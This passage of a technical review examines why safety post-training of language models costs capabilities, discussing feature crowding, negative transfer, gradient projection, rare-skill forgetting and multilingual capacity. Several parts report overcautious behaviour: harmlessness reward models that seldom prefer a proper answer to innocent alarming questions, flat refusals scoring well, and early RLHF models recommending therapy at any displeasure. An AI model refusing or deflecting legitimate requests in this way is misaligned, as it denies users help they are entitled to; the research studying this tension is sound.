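Young describes the whole effect of post-training as a single shift at one layer, averaged over inputs. This leaves out the possibility that post-training changes activations only on some inputs. A refusal feature that activates only on dangerous requests does not interfere with the model's arithmetic, however much the two directions overlap. Superposition works because features are rarely active together. A constant shift is active on every input, so it can interfere with arithmetic, as can a poorly trained refusal feature that also activates on harmless questions. How much of the tax comes from crowding may therefore depend on how selectively safety features activate, which width alone does not determine.

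The theory also assumes small changes. Young acknowledges that after a large change, the KL penalty is no longer quadratic and the safety and capability directions may rotate. Bai and colleagues used only a very weak KL penalty, so the assumption may not hold for the experiments that prompted the question.

Random packing is a further simplification. In the worked example, the 50 incidental capabilities need not overlap with safety, because 1,024 dimensions leave room for all of them to be perpendicular to it. The crowding must come from the many other features in the network. Training may also protect the most important features from overlap. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which important features get their own dimensions and less important ones share. They also report that features that occur together form clusters, while features that rarely occur together can point in opposite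 directions along the same dimension with little interference. If a real network arranges its features like this, the incidental overlap between safety and a major skill could be well above or below $1/d$.

Young's theory accounts for five findings, but all of them predate it. The scaling law still needs a real test, such as measuring the tax on each task in models of different widths.

One study, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), suggests that crowding is only part of the explanation. The researchers compared the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, of about 1B to 7B parameters, before and after alignment or safety training and extracted the directions that had changed most. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update along those directions. This raised mathematics scores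 more than keeping an equally large part along random directions. After the harmful training, keeping the part along the same directions also made the models more harmful. In a second experiment, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. This lowered mathematics scores more than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

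The directions that safety training changes most therefore seem to affect the model's behaviour in general. This is hard to explain if the overlap arises only because unrelated features happen to lie close together. If safety and mathematics both depend on the same general-purpose directions, much of their overlap is closer to Young's intrinsic kind, and extra width would not remove it. However, Ponkshe and colleagues studied weight updates rather than activation shifts in these experiments, and they did not measure how the overlap changes with width.

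## Negative transfer: how objectives trained in one network hurt each other

If safety and mathematics depend on the same directions inside a network, training for one can help or harm the other. Researchers who train a single network on several tasks call the harmful case negative transfer, and they studied it for years before anyone measured an alignment tax. Too little shared capacity is one cause, but a network with ample capacity can still damage one skill while learning another.

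Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, define transfer by comparing a network trained on a target task alone with one trained on the target task and a second task. Transfer is positive if adding the second task raises the target's score on held-out data, and negative if it lowers the score. A negative inner product between the two tasks' gradients, the directions in which their losses rise fastest, is a common sign of negative transfer. *CRLoMTL* (2026) also lists unequal difficulty and unequal amounts of data as causes.

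Multitask training trains on every task throughout, but safety training usually starts after pretraining has ended, so the losses on older skills no longer influence the updates. This difference matters even in a tiny network.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a network has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$. It performs a general skill perfectly when $x + y = 2$, and it is perfectly safe when $x = 3$:

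$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{skill}} = (x + y - 2)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = (x - 3)^2$$

Training starts at $x = 1.5$ and $y = 1$, where the skill loss is 0.25 and the safety loss is 2.25. The gradients are $g_{\text{skill}} = (1, 1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (-3, 0)$, and their inner product is −3. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the safety loss moves the network to $(1.8, 1)$. The safety loss falls to 1.44, but the skill loss rises to 0.64. The first-order estimate from the inner product is 0.55, and the other 0.09 comes from the curvature of the skill loss.

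If safety training continues until its loss is zero, $x$ reaches 3, $y$ stays at 1 and the skill loss reaches 4. Yet the network has room for both objectives, because both losses are zero at $(3, -1)$. Training on the sum of the two losses would reach that point.

Another way to limit the damage is to subtract from each safety step the part that lies along the skill gradient. At the start this leaves

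$$(-3, 0) - \tfrac{-3}{2}(1, 1) = (-1.5,\ 1.5)$$

A step of size 0.1 now leads to $(1.65, 0.85)$. The skill loss is still 0.25, and the safety loss has fallen to 1.82. The safety loss falls more slowly than before, but it still reaches zero eventually.

Capacity becomes a constraint if $y$ is frozen at 1. The skill then requires $x = 1$ while safety requires $x = 3$, so no training method can satisfy both.

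| Training method | End point $(x, y)$ | Skill loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety loss only | (3, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Safety loss only, with the conflicting part removed | (3, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both losses together | (3, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Both losses together, $y$ frozen | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |

A network may lose a skill after safety training only because nothing in the training protected that skill, so the loss does not show that the network was too small.

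### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, built a training method on this kind of subtraction. It compares the gradients of each pair of tasks. When their inner product is negative, it replaces the gradient of task $i$ with

$$g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

and treats task $j$ in the same way. It leaves gradients alone when they agree, so tasks can still help each other.

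Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own, because their average still points towards a lower total loss. They expect serious harm when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the average, and the curvature makes a step help the dominant task less, and hurt the other task more, than the gradients predict. Ordinary safety training is an extreme case of dominance, since the older skills contribute no gradient.

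In a simulated robotics benchmark of 50 tasks, a single network solved about 70% of the tasks when trained with gradient surgery and fewer than half without it. Separate networks also reached 70%, but needed about 15 million more samples. On a set of 20 image classification tasks, one shared network with surgery scored 71%, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Surgery adds no parameters, so at least some of the negative transfer came from how the networks were trained.

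Gradient surgery has a limit that does depend on network size. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing remains after the subtraction and training stalls. In a network with one shared parameter, every conflict is like this. Additional parameters provide other directions to move in, so harm may be easier to avoid in a larger network, even if there was always enough storage capacity. Removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right, either. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that surgery has no clear objective at each step and works well only if it compares the tasks in random order.

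Some evidence suggests that conflict becomes rarer with scale. *PiKE* (2025) reports that gradient conflicts are common in small language models but rare in large-scale language model training, where task gradients mostly agree or are nearly perpendicular. However, it counts a conflict only when a task's gradient opposes the combined gradient, which includes that task's own contribution, so it can miss conflicts between pairs of tasks. It also studies training on a mixture of data, rather than adding safety later. *NeuronGuard* (2026) finds that the gradients for safety and for a user's own task conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps.

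### How much capacity tasks should share

Wu and colleagues studied capacity directly, in networks with one module that all tasks share and a separate output module for each task. Capacity here means the width $r$ of the shared module, the number of features it passes to the output modules.

In the simplest version, each of $k$ tasks is a linear regression that needs only one feature. If $r \geq k$, the shared module can supply the ideal feature for every task, and each output module can pick out its own. Wu and colleagues prove that the best joint solution can then give every task exactly the answer it would have learned alone, so the tasks neither harm nor help each other. If $r < k$, the tasks have to share features, which can help a task with little data if the tasks are similar enough. Having similar answers does not guarantee this benefit. In one simulation, two tasks had nearly the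 same correct answer but their inputs varied along different directions, and the second task harmed the first until it had enough data of its own.

They then trained a recurrent language network on six text classification tasks, with shared widths from 5 to 500. The best width was 100, far below the total of 1,205 for the six best single-task networks. Average accuracy was 85.1% with sharing and 82.6% without, but an average over benchmarks can hide losses on individual tasks. Sharing lowered accuracy on two of the six, from 85.7% to 78.7% for identifying types of question and from 91.5% to 89.5% for detecting subjective sentences.

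The capacity hypothesis does not fully explain these results. A network with unlimited spare capacity could learn safety separately and leave its other skills unchanged, so its alignment tax would be zero. The bonuses in the largest models require positive transfer, meaning that the new training improves something the old skills also use, such as the ability to follow instructions.

The theorem doesn't carry over neatly to language models, which have no separate output module for each task and train on safety after the other skills. Wu and colleagues note that theoretical work on networks with far more parameters than their data requires concerns a very different regime. But the gap remains even without the theorem, because having room to avoid overwriting a skill doesn't explain why the skill would improve.

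### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Objectives within alignment training can also conflict with each other. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on mixtures of data ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, each with 42,000 comparisons in total. Models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant to the other kind would be right about half the time, so these models must have learned a preference that gives the wrong answer on that data. For example, a model that always prefers the more cooperative answer will favour an answer that helps with a bank robbery.

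Larger preference models were better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together, and their performance depended less on the exact mixture of the two. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13M model and by only 1.5% in the 52B model. Limited storage is very unlikely to explain the smaller model's larger drop, since the labels would fill far less than 1% of even the 13M model's capacity.

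Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. Such a model can apply a different standard to each, so the objectives stop competing. They also found that harmful requests were easier to detect from the internal activations of larger models. A detector trained on ten harmful examples ranked a harmful request above an ordinary one about 94% of the time using the 52B model's activations, and 86% using the 13M model's. Even the smallest model therefore represented much of the distinction, but its preference judgments may not have used it.

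Some of the tension also came from the data. In the harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data contained many examples of behaviour to avoid but few of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A flat refusal could easily score well. Some early RLHF models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Additional objectives do not always conflict, since large preference models also learned to judge summaries without getting worse at judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

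Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the tension inside the networks. They trained 54 reward models (another name for preference models) on the data from Bai and colleagues, using six pretrained models and three random seeds, with versions for helpfulness, harmlessness and both. One test measured how often the models preferred a proper answer when a question sounded alarming but was innocent. The harmlessness models did so 6% of the time, the helpfulness models 91% and the mixed models 64%.

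The helpfulness and harmlessness sets each contained the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, against 30% for randomly chosen neurons with the same distribution across layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

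They then copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-objective models into the mixed ones. On harmlessness tests, activations from the helpfulness and harmlessness models tended to push accuracy in opposite directions. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives compete for the same neurons. The evidence is much weaker on helpfulness tests, where their agreement score was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, close to no pattern.

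Their validation results can also be compared by size. The last column below is the gap between the mixed model and the average of the two single-objective models.

| Pretrained model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Mixed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6.1 points |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.0 points |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 1.0 point |
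| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | 5.9 points |

The SmolLM2 models fit the pattern that Bai and colleagues found, but the GPT-2 models do not. GPT-2 large may be a poor test, since its mixed version varied much more between seeds than any other model. Even so, size does not guarantee that two objectives can be trained together without interference. All these results come from models that judge answers, so they are only indirect evidence about skills lost by a model that writes answers.

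### Removing the conflict from safety updates

Sun and colleagues tested the role of conflict in safety training itself. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, works as follows:

1. Choose a small reference set for each general ability worth protecting. They used 200 examples for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each set.
3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$, and drop any that are nearly redundant.
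4. Compute the safety gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ and subtract everything that lies along those vectors: $\tilde g = g_{\text{safe}} - U U^\top g_{\text{safe}}$.
5. Update the model with $\tilde g$, and recompute the reference gradients every few steps.

Unlike gradient surgery, which removes only the conflicting part of a gradient, this method also removes the helpful part, so to a first approximation it prevents an alignment bonus as well as an alignment tax.

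The average gains that Sun and colleagues report are a poor guide to how well projection works. They are averages of percentage changes on ten benchmarks, including SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The starting score on SimpleQA is so low that a small change in it becomes a large percentage change. In the two-step pipeline on the 7B Qwen model, projection raised the SimpleQA score from 0.53% to 3.03%, against 3.33% before safety training. That 2.5-point increase accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points that projection added to the average gain. On the Llama model, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement.

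Individual benchmarks are more informative. Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen models of three sizes to imitate refusals and other safe answers, with these results:

| Model | Benchmark | Before | Plain safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Following instructions | 22.6 | 17.2 | 23.8 |
| 0.5B | General knowledge | 37.1 | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| 0.5B | Resisting jailbreaks | 38.4 | 86.5 | 85.4 |
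| 3B | Following instructions | 54.7 | 51.4 | 54.0 |
| 3B | General knowledge | 65.4 | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| 3B | Resisting jailbreaks | 43.1 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| 7B | Following instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 7B | General knowledge | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| 7B | Resisting jailbreaks | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 |

The 0.5B result is the strongest evidence against a simple capacity explanation. Plain safety training lowered this model's instruction-following score by about a quarter. With projection, the score did not fall, and the model kept nearly all of the safety gain. The network was the same size both times, so it had enough capacity for both behaviours, and most of the conflict was avoidable.

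Sun and colleagues compared projection with averaging the weights of the safety-trained 7B model and the original. Averaging recovered most of the lost instruction following, with a score of 61.7, but resistance to jailbreaks fell to 66.7. Projection did better on both measures, so it does more than weaken the safety training.

Larger networks may still avoid conflict between objectives without projection, in which case projection should help less as models grow. It raised instruction following by 6.7 points at 0.5B, 2.6 at 3B and 5.7 at 7B. These gains don't decline steadily, but three models are too few to show whether size matters.

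Projection also fails in some cases. It barely reduced the 7B model's loss of accuracy on deliberately altered text, which fell from 77.6 to 69.5 with plain safety training and to 69.7 with projection. It can weaken safety too. In the two-step pipeline on Llama, the refusal rate on toxic requests from real conversations was 59.4% without projection and 45.8% with it.

It is also unclear which skills the reference sets protect. In preference training on the 7B model, helpfulness examples alone did little to restore the SimpleQA score, while truthfulness examples recovered most of the loss. That suggests each set protects its own skill. But when Sun and colleagues replaced both sets with 200 school mathematics problems during supervised training, the SimpleQA score still rose from 0.79% to 3.44%. Mathematics problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests. They may instead protect a general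 habit of answering questions, which training on refusals would weaken, in which case part of this tax is not a loss of knowledge.

The method's guarantee also covers only small steps. When Sun and colleagues computed the reference gradients once and never updated them, the 7B model scored 58.0 on following instructions, barely more than it did with plain safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes a similar problem in reverse, where later fine-tuning on an unrelated task damages safety. The first updates may be perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, but gradient descent does not keep later updates perpendicular.

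## Why larger networks keep rare skills

A larger network may avoid some interference without any change to its training method. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small network's units go to the most common tasks in its training data, and that updates for those tasks keep erasing what the network learns about rare ones. The theory concerns pretraining, so applying it to the alignment tax takes extra assumptions.

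### A network keeps its most useful features

Huang and colleagues began with a mixture of up to 32 regression tasks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and the correct answer to a task depends on a few directions in the input space, called the task's features. Different tasks use different features, all perpendicular to one another. The network compresses the input to $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the network's width, and a separate output layer for each task computes an answer from them. In most experiments, task frequencies followed a steep power law. With 32 tasks, the most common one supplied about 62% of the examples and the rarest about 0.06%.

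Let $\pi_k$ be the frequency of task $k$, and let $\lambda_{k,j}$ be the strength of its feature $j$, meaning the squared error that the task suffers if the network leaves that feature out. The utility of the feature is

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

The network's average error is the total utility of the features it leaves out. Error is therefore lowest when the network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, and Huang and colleagues prove that no mixture of features does better.

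Suppose a common task supplies 80% of the examples and a rare task 20%, and each has three features:

| Feature | Strength | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

A network of width 2 keeps the common task's first two features, and its error on the rare task stays at 1.7, the same as with no training on that task. It could keep the first feature of each task instead, but that would raise its average error from 0.50 to 0.70. A network of width 4 also keeps the rare task's first feature and the common task's third, and its error on the rare task falls to 0.7.

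Increasing the rare task's share of the examples can also preserve the skill, without adding width. If the rare task supplied 40% of the examples, its first feature would have a utility of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the common task's second feature, so even the width-2 network would keep the rare task's feature. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* presents this as a practical alternative to building larger models.

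The results of training matched the rule well. When each of 32 tasks had a single feature, a network of width $N$ learned almost exactly the $N$ most common tasks. Training the narrow networks for a million steps, ten times the usual number, did not help. Their error on the remaining tasks was still close to that of a network that had learned nothing about them. When some tasks had more strong features than others, however, frequency alone did not always decide the order, and a network sometimes learned a simple rare task before it had finished a complex common one.

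### How a narrow network learns a rare task and loses it

The utility rule describes the best solution for a given width. Huang and colleagues also explain why gradient descent ends up there. Let $\delta$ be the error that remains on the common tasks, weighted by their frequency, and let $\mu_1$ be the highest utility of any common feature. The combined gradient of the common tasks can be no larger than

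$$2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta}$$

In the example, the width-2 network leaves out the common task's third feature, so $\delta = 0.16$ and the limit is about 0.72. The width-4 network fits the common task perfectly, so the limit is zero and common examples no longer change the network.

This is only an upper limit, and the common gradient is also zero in the width-2 network once it has settled on its best solution. The difference appears when a rare example arrives. In the width-2 network, learning the rare feature means turning a unit away from a common one. If the unit that holds the common task's second feature turns by an angle $\theta$ towards the rare task's first feature, the average error changes by

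$$(0.4 - 0.2)\sin^2\theta$$

The error goes up, so later training turns the unit back. In the width-4 network, three units can represent the common features, which leaves the fourth free. Turning the free unit towards the rare feature lowers the error by $0.2\sin^2\theta$ without making the common task worse.

A network with one unit shows how quickly the narrow network forgets. Suppose the unit points almost entirely along a common feature, and a rare example has just turned it slightly towards a rare feature. Each common example then multiplies this small angle by $1 - 2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.01$, about 82% of the angle remains after 10 common examples and 13% after 100. If the next rare example comes much later than that, almost nothing the unit learned from the last one remains.

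To test this, Huang and colleagues held back the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps did more harm at every width, but the effect was much larger in narrow networks.

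### The same pattern in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo architecture, at sizes of about 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of text. They inserted two artificial tasks into the pretraining text that ordinary text would not contain. For these tasks, they chose 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and predicts a label for whether the first number is smaller. In the modular addition task, it predicts the token whose number is the sum of the two, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. For each task, they trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the other half, so a model could pass only by working out the hidden numbers.

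Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than small ones did and also got the unseen pairs right. Only the larger models learned the rule for modular addition, and only when examples were frequent enough.

To test whether small models simply learn more slowly, Huang and colleagues compared models at the same level of general language performance. When the comparison task appeared at least ten times per batch, models of all sizes improved on it along roughly the same curve, so larger models only learned faster. At one example per batch, the small models followed the larger ones for a while and then levelled off, each at its own loss, which slow learning would not produce.

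The researchers also measured interference directly. In these runs, 100 comparison examples arrived together every 100 batches. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they calculated the cosine similarity between each batch's gradient and the gradient of the whole task. A similarity of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Model | Whole batch, when task examples arrive | Ordinary text only |
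|---|---|---|
| 20M | Swings widely from batch to batch | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Close to 0 |
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 20M model, ordinary text moved the task's neurons about as strongly as the task itself did. The average of 0.10 is positive, which on its own would help the task, so the evidence for interference is the large swings. Part of the difference between models may be geometric, because the 1B model is about 11 times as wide and the similarity between random directions shrinks with the square root of their dimension. If the researchers measured the same number of neurons in each model, width alone would make the swings about 3.3 times smaller in the 1B model, compared with the observed 4.5 times. That fits Young's account of incidental overlap.

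The experiment does not fully separate model size from training per parameter. If every model trained on all 210 billion tokens, the 20M model saw about 10,000 tokens per parameter and the 4B model about 50. Huang and colleagues also say that other explanations may be true alongside theirs, including that larger networks are more sample-efficient and can represent more complex functions.

### When early data get in the way of later data

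For post-training, the order of the data matters as well as their frequency. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) studied how early training makes a network worse at learning later data, which they call primacy bias. They measured how much higher the final error on a target task was when training began with other data rather than with the target task.

Their clearest results come from small image classifiers of different widths, trained to recognize digits, clothing or Japanese characters. Some networks spent their first 30,000 updates on images with random labels. All the networks then received 120,000 updates, three-quarters of them on the real task. Narrow networks that had started on random labels ended up clearly less accurate than equally narrow ones that had started on the real task. The gap almost disappeared in wide networks. By the end, networks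 of every size had mostly forgotten the random labels, but the early training on them still reduced the narrow networks' accuracy.

Harwani and Zheng suggest that narrow networks have to reuse units that early training has already shaped. They listed the most active units in each hidden layer on the random-label data after the first phase, and again on the real task at the end. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has 100 units and they share 50, the index is 50/150, or about 0.33. The overlap generally fell as networks got wider, roughly tracking the primacy bias. Having more units does not by itself explain the drop, since two random selections of 10% of the units have an expected index of about 0.05 at any width. But when the lists were shortened to only the very most active units, the overlap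 rose again in the largest networks. The evidence is also correlational, because they did not test whether forcing a network to use fresh units removes the bias.

Harwani and Zheng repeated the experiment with language models of 100M, 500M and 1B parameters. Each model spent the first half of training on either English or other data (code, mathematics, German or Finnish), and the second half on a mixture that was three-quarters English. Starting with other data led to a higher final loss on English at all three sizes. This is weaker evidence than the image experiments because English made up 87.5% of training for the models that started with it and 37.5% for the others. They say each phase was largely long enough for the models to converge, but the 1B model trained on only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, so more English would probably have helped it. These runs also don't show that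 size protects a language model, since the harm appeared at every size and training length grew with size.

Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, mixes some of the later data into training from the start. At each step, a batch from a fixed tenth of the later data has a 30% chance of replacing the normal batch. In the 1B models, this lowered the loss on English for every combination of datasets and also lowered the average loss over English and the earlier data. Some of the improvement may come from the changed mixture, because exposure raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56%, closer to the equal weight English has in the average. In separate tests on text classifiers, smaller models needed more exposure to recover, up to 20–30% of updates.

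In a variation closer to post-training, the 100M models trained on English first and then on another kind of data, with no English in the second half. Early exposure to the second kind of data lowered the average loss in all four cases, partly because the models forgot less English.

### What carries over to alignment training

During pretraining, a wanted behaviour such as declining a dangerous request is rare and competes with a huge amount of other text. Post-training usually leaves out the old data, so every old feature has zero utility and the utility rule cannot rank them. In the regression model, what gets overwritten depends instead on the gradient, which turns each unit towards a new feature in proportion to how far the unit already points that way, regardless of how useful the unit was before.

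In pretraining, large networks protect rare skills because they fit the common tasks well enough for the gradients from those tasks to fade. The explanation changes in post-training, where the damage comes from the new objective. A large network might still do better if it fits that objective sooner, so that the new gradients fade before they do much harm. This extension of the theory is plausible, but Huang and colleagues did not test it.

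Pretraining could also affect the tax by giving a large model features for a rare behaviour, which post-training can then strengthen. A small model without those features has to alter ones that other skills use. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found a similar effect by changing the data instead of the model size. When they mixed some of the post-training data into the pretraining of 135M and 1B models, the models later lost less performance on general web text. Their theoretical explanation uses a two-layer linear network, in which a feature that is missing when post-training starts stays missing, so the network can learn the new task only by distorting features that older tasks also use. Real networks can form new features during post-training, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

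The utility rule applies more directly if developers use replay, which mixes some old data into the new training data. Suppose the common and rare tasks from before now share each batch equally with a new objective, which has two features of strengths 1 and 0.5. The new features have utilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and the utility of every old feature halves. The table shows the errors before and after post-training, assuming the network reaches the best solution for its width.

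| Width | Error on the common task | Error on the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 1.7 → 1.7 |
| 4 | 0 → 0.2 | 0.7 → 1.7 |
| 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The width-4 network loses everything it had learned about the rare task but only a minor feature of the common one. The widest network has room for all eight features and loses nothing. The narrowest never learned the rare task, so everything it loses comes from the common one. These results predict that a model will lose its rare, low-utility skills first, provided it had learned them.

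### Whether rare skills go first

The best support comes from experiments that damage models without training them. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) applied seven kinds of damage to eight instruction-tuned models, including random noise in the weights and standard compression methods. Of the capital cities a model originally knew, it tended to lose first those that the pretraining text rarely mentioned alongside their country. The median rank correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42, compared with only 0.08 for answers that the model could copy from the prompt. So models seem to store rare facts less securely. However, noise and compression don't train a model toward a new objective, as alignment does, and the direction of an alignment update may matter more than how fragile a fact is.

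Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied forgetting during actual fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identifier codes of 400 terms from a biological database and tracked 43 codes it already knew. The model got 24 of these wrong at some point during training. How often a term or its code appeared in the biomedical literature did not significantly predict which codes the model lost. Being in the new training data did significantly predict whether a code was lost, and reduced the rate of loss by about 90%. With so few codes, the study could easily have missed an effect of frequency, and its estimate did point towards the model keeping more of the codes that appeared often in the literature.

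Those results suggest a rival prediction, that models lose whatever the new data leave out. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) supports it for vocabulary. In a 410M model, forgetting rose from 0.043 to 0.657 nats as the fine-tuning data left out more of the vocabulary, and forgetting followed the same order in two larger models. The two predictions are hard to tell apart in alignment training, because a small set of conversations will leave out most rare facts.

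Evidence from ordinary post-training is only suggestive. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) counted the questions that models answered correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterwards, correcting for lucky guesses. After instruction tuning, the losses were low to moderate overall and highest for questions about culture and general knowledge. These questions may depend on rarer facts than the others, but the study did not measure how rare the facts were.

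A wrong answer may also mean that the model can no longer recall a fact it still stores. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts tested from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but the gap in recall of the stored facts was much larger. If post-training makes recall a little harder, rare facts would be the first to disappear from a model's answers, even if post-training had overwritten none of them.

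## The curse of multilinguality as a comparison

Researchers have studied how one network serves many purposes for longer in multilingual models than in alignment training. They have trained networks of fixed size on anything from one language to several hundred. Beyond some number of languages, performance on each one usually falls, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. The decline is smaller in larger models, which seems to support the capacity hypothesis. However, each new language adds a large amount of text, and some of the decline comes from training less on each language rather than from limited capacity.

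### Seven, thirty and a hundred languages

The term "curse of multilinguality" comes from Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained models to fill in missing words in up to 100 languages, then tested them on XNLI, a benchmark in 15 languages that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved accuracy, especially in languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu, which benefited from what the model learned in other languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

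They then made the network wider as they added languages, from 768 dimensions for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language model, but the 100-language model still did worse. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to the vocabulary, which was fixed at 150,000 tokens and so left fewer tokens for each language. In another test, they enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters constant, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. At least part of the curse therefore depends on how a model's parameters are divided between the vocabulary and the rest of the network, not only on how many it has.

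### How much larger the model must be

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how much extra size new languages require. They trained models of 10M to 8B parameters on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share for each, and compared them with models trained on one or two languages. They fitted the loss on a given language with the formula

$$L = L_\infty + A\,K^{\phi} N^{-\alpha} + B\,K^{\psi} D_t^{-\beta}$$

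Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters, and $D_t$ the number of training tokens in the language being tested. The $N$ term is the loss due to limited model size, and the $D_t$ term is the loss due to limited data. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data.

The fitted exponents on the number of languages are $\phi = 0.11$ in the size term and $\psi = -0.04$ in the data term. If $N$ and $D_t$ stay fixed, doubling the number of languages raises the size term by about 8% and lowers the data term by about 3%. Extra languages therefore take up capacity, but their data also helps the model learn the language being tested.

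This combination can harm a small model and help a large one. The size term shrinks as $N$ grows, so in a large enough model the benefit to the data term outweighs the harm. The alignment tax has a similar pattern.

To keep both terms constant when the number of languages grows from $K$ to $rK$, a developer has to increase the model size and the total training data by

$$\frac{N'}{N} = r^{\phi/\alpha}, \qquad \frac{D'_{\text{tot}}}{D_{\text{tot}}} = r^{1+\psi/\beta}$$

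Longpre and colleagues calculate that training on four times as many languages requires 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much data. This gives $\phi/\alpha = \ln 1.4/\ln 4 \approx 0.24$ and $1+\psi/\beta \approx 0.73$. Doubling the number of languages therefore requires a model $2^{0.24} \approx 1.18$ times as large and $2^{0.73} \approx 1.66$ times as much data. InfoQ (2026) reports the same figures for doubling.

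An 18% larger model is enough only if the developer also supplies the extra text. Otherwise each language gets half as much text as before, and the model has to be much larger to compensate. The last column of the table gives the solution to the same formula with total data held fixed, using the implied values $\alpha \approx 0.45$ and $\beta \approx 0.15$. This calculation assumes that the original model had the best balance of size and data for its training budget.

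| Number of languages | Model size | Total data | Data per language | Model size if total data stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | ×1.18 | ×1.66 | ×0.83 | about ×2.1 |
| ×4 | ×1.4 | ×2.74 | ×0.69 | about ×6 |

With about 14 times as many languages and no extra data, no model would be large enough, because the shortage of text in each language would cancel out any gain from size. Much of the apparent lack of capacity in a multilingual model may therefore come from too little training.

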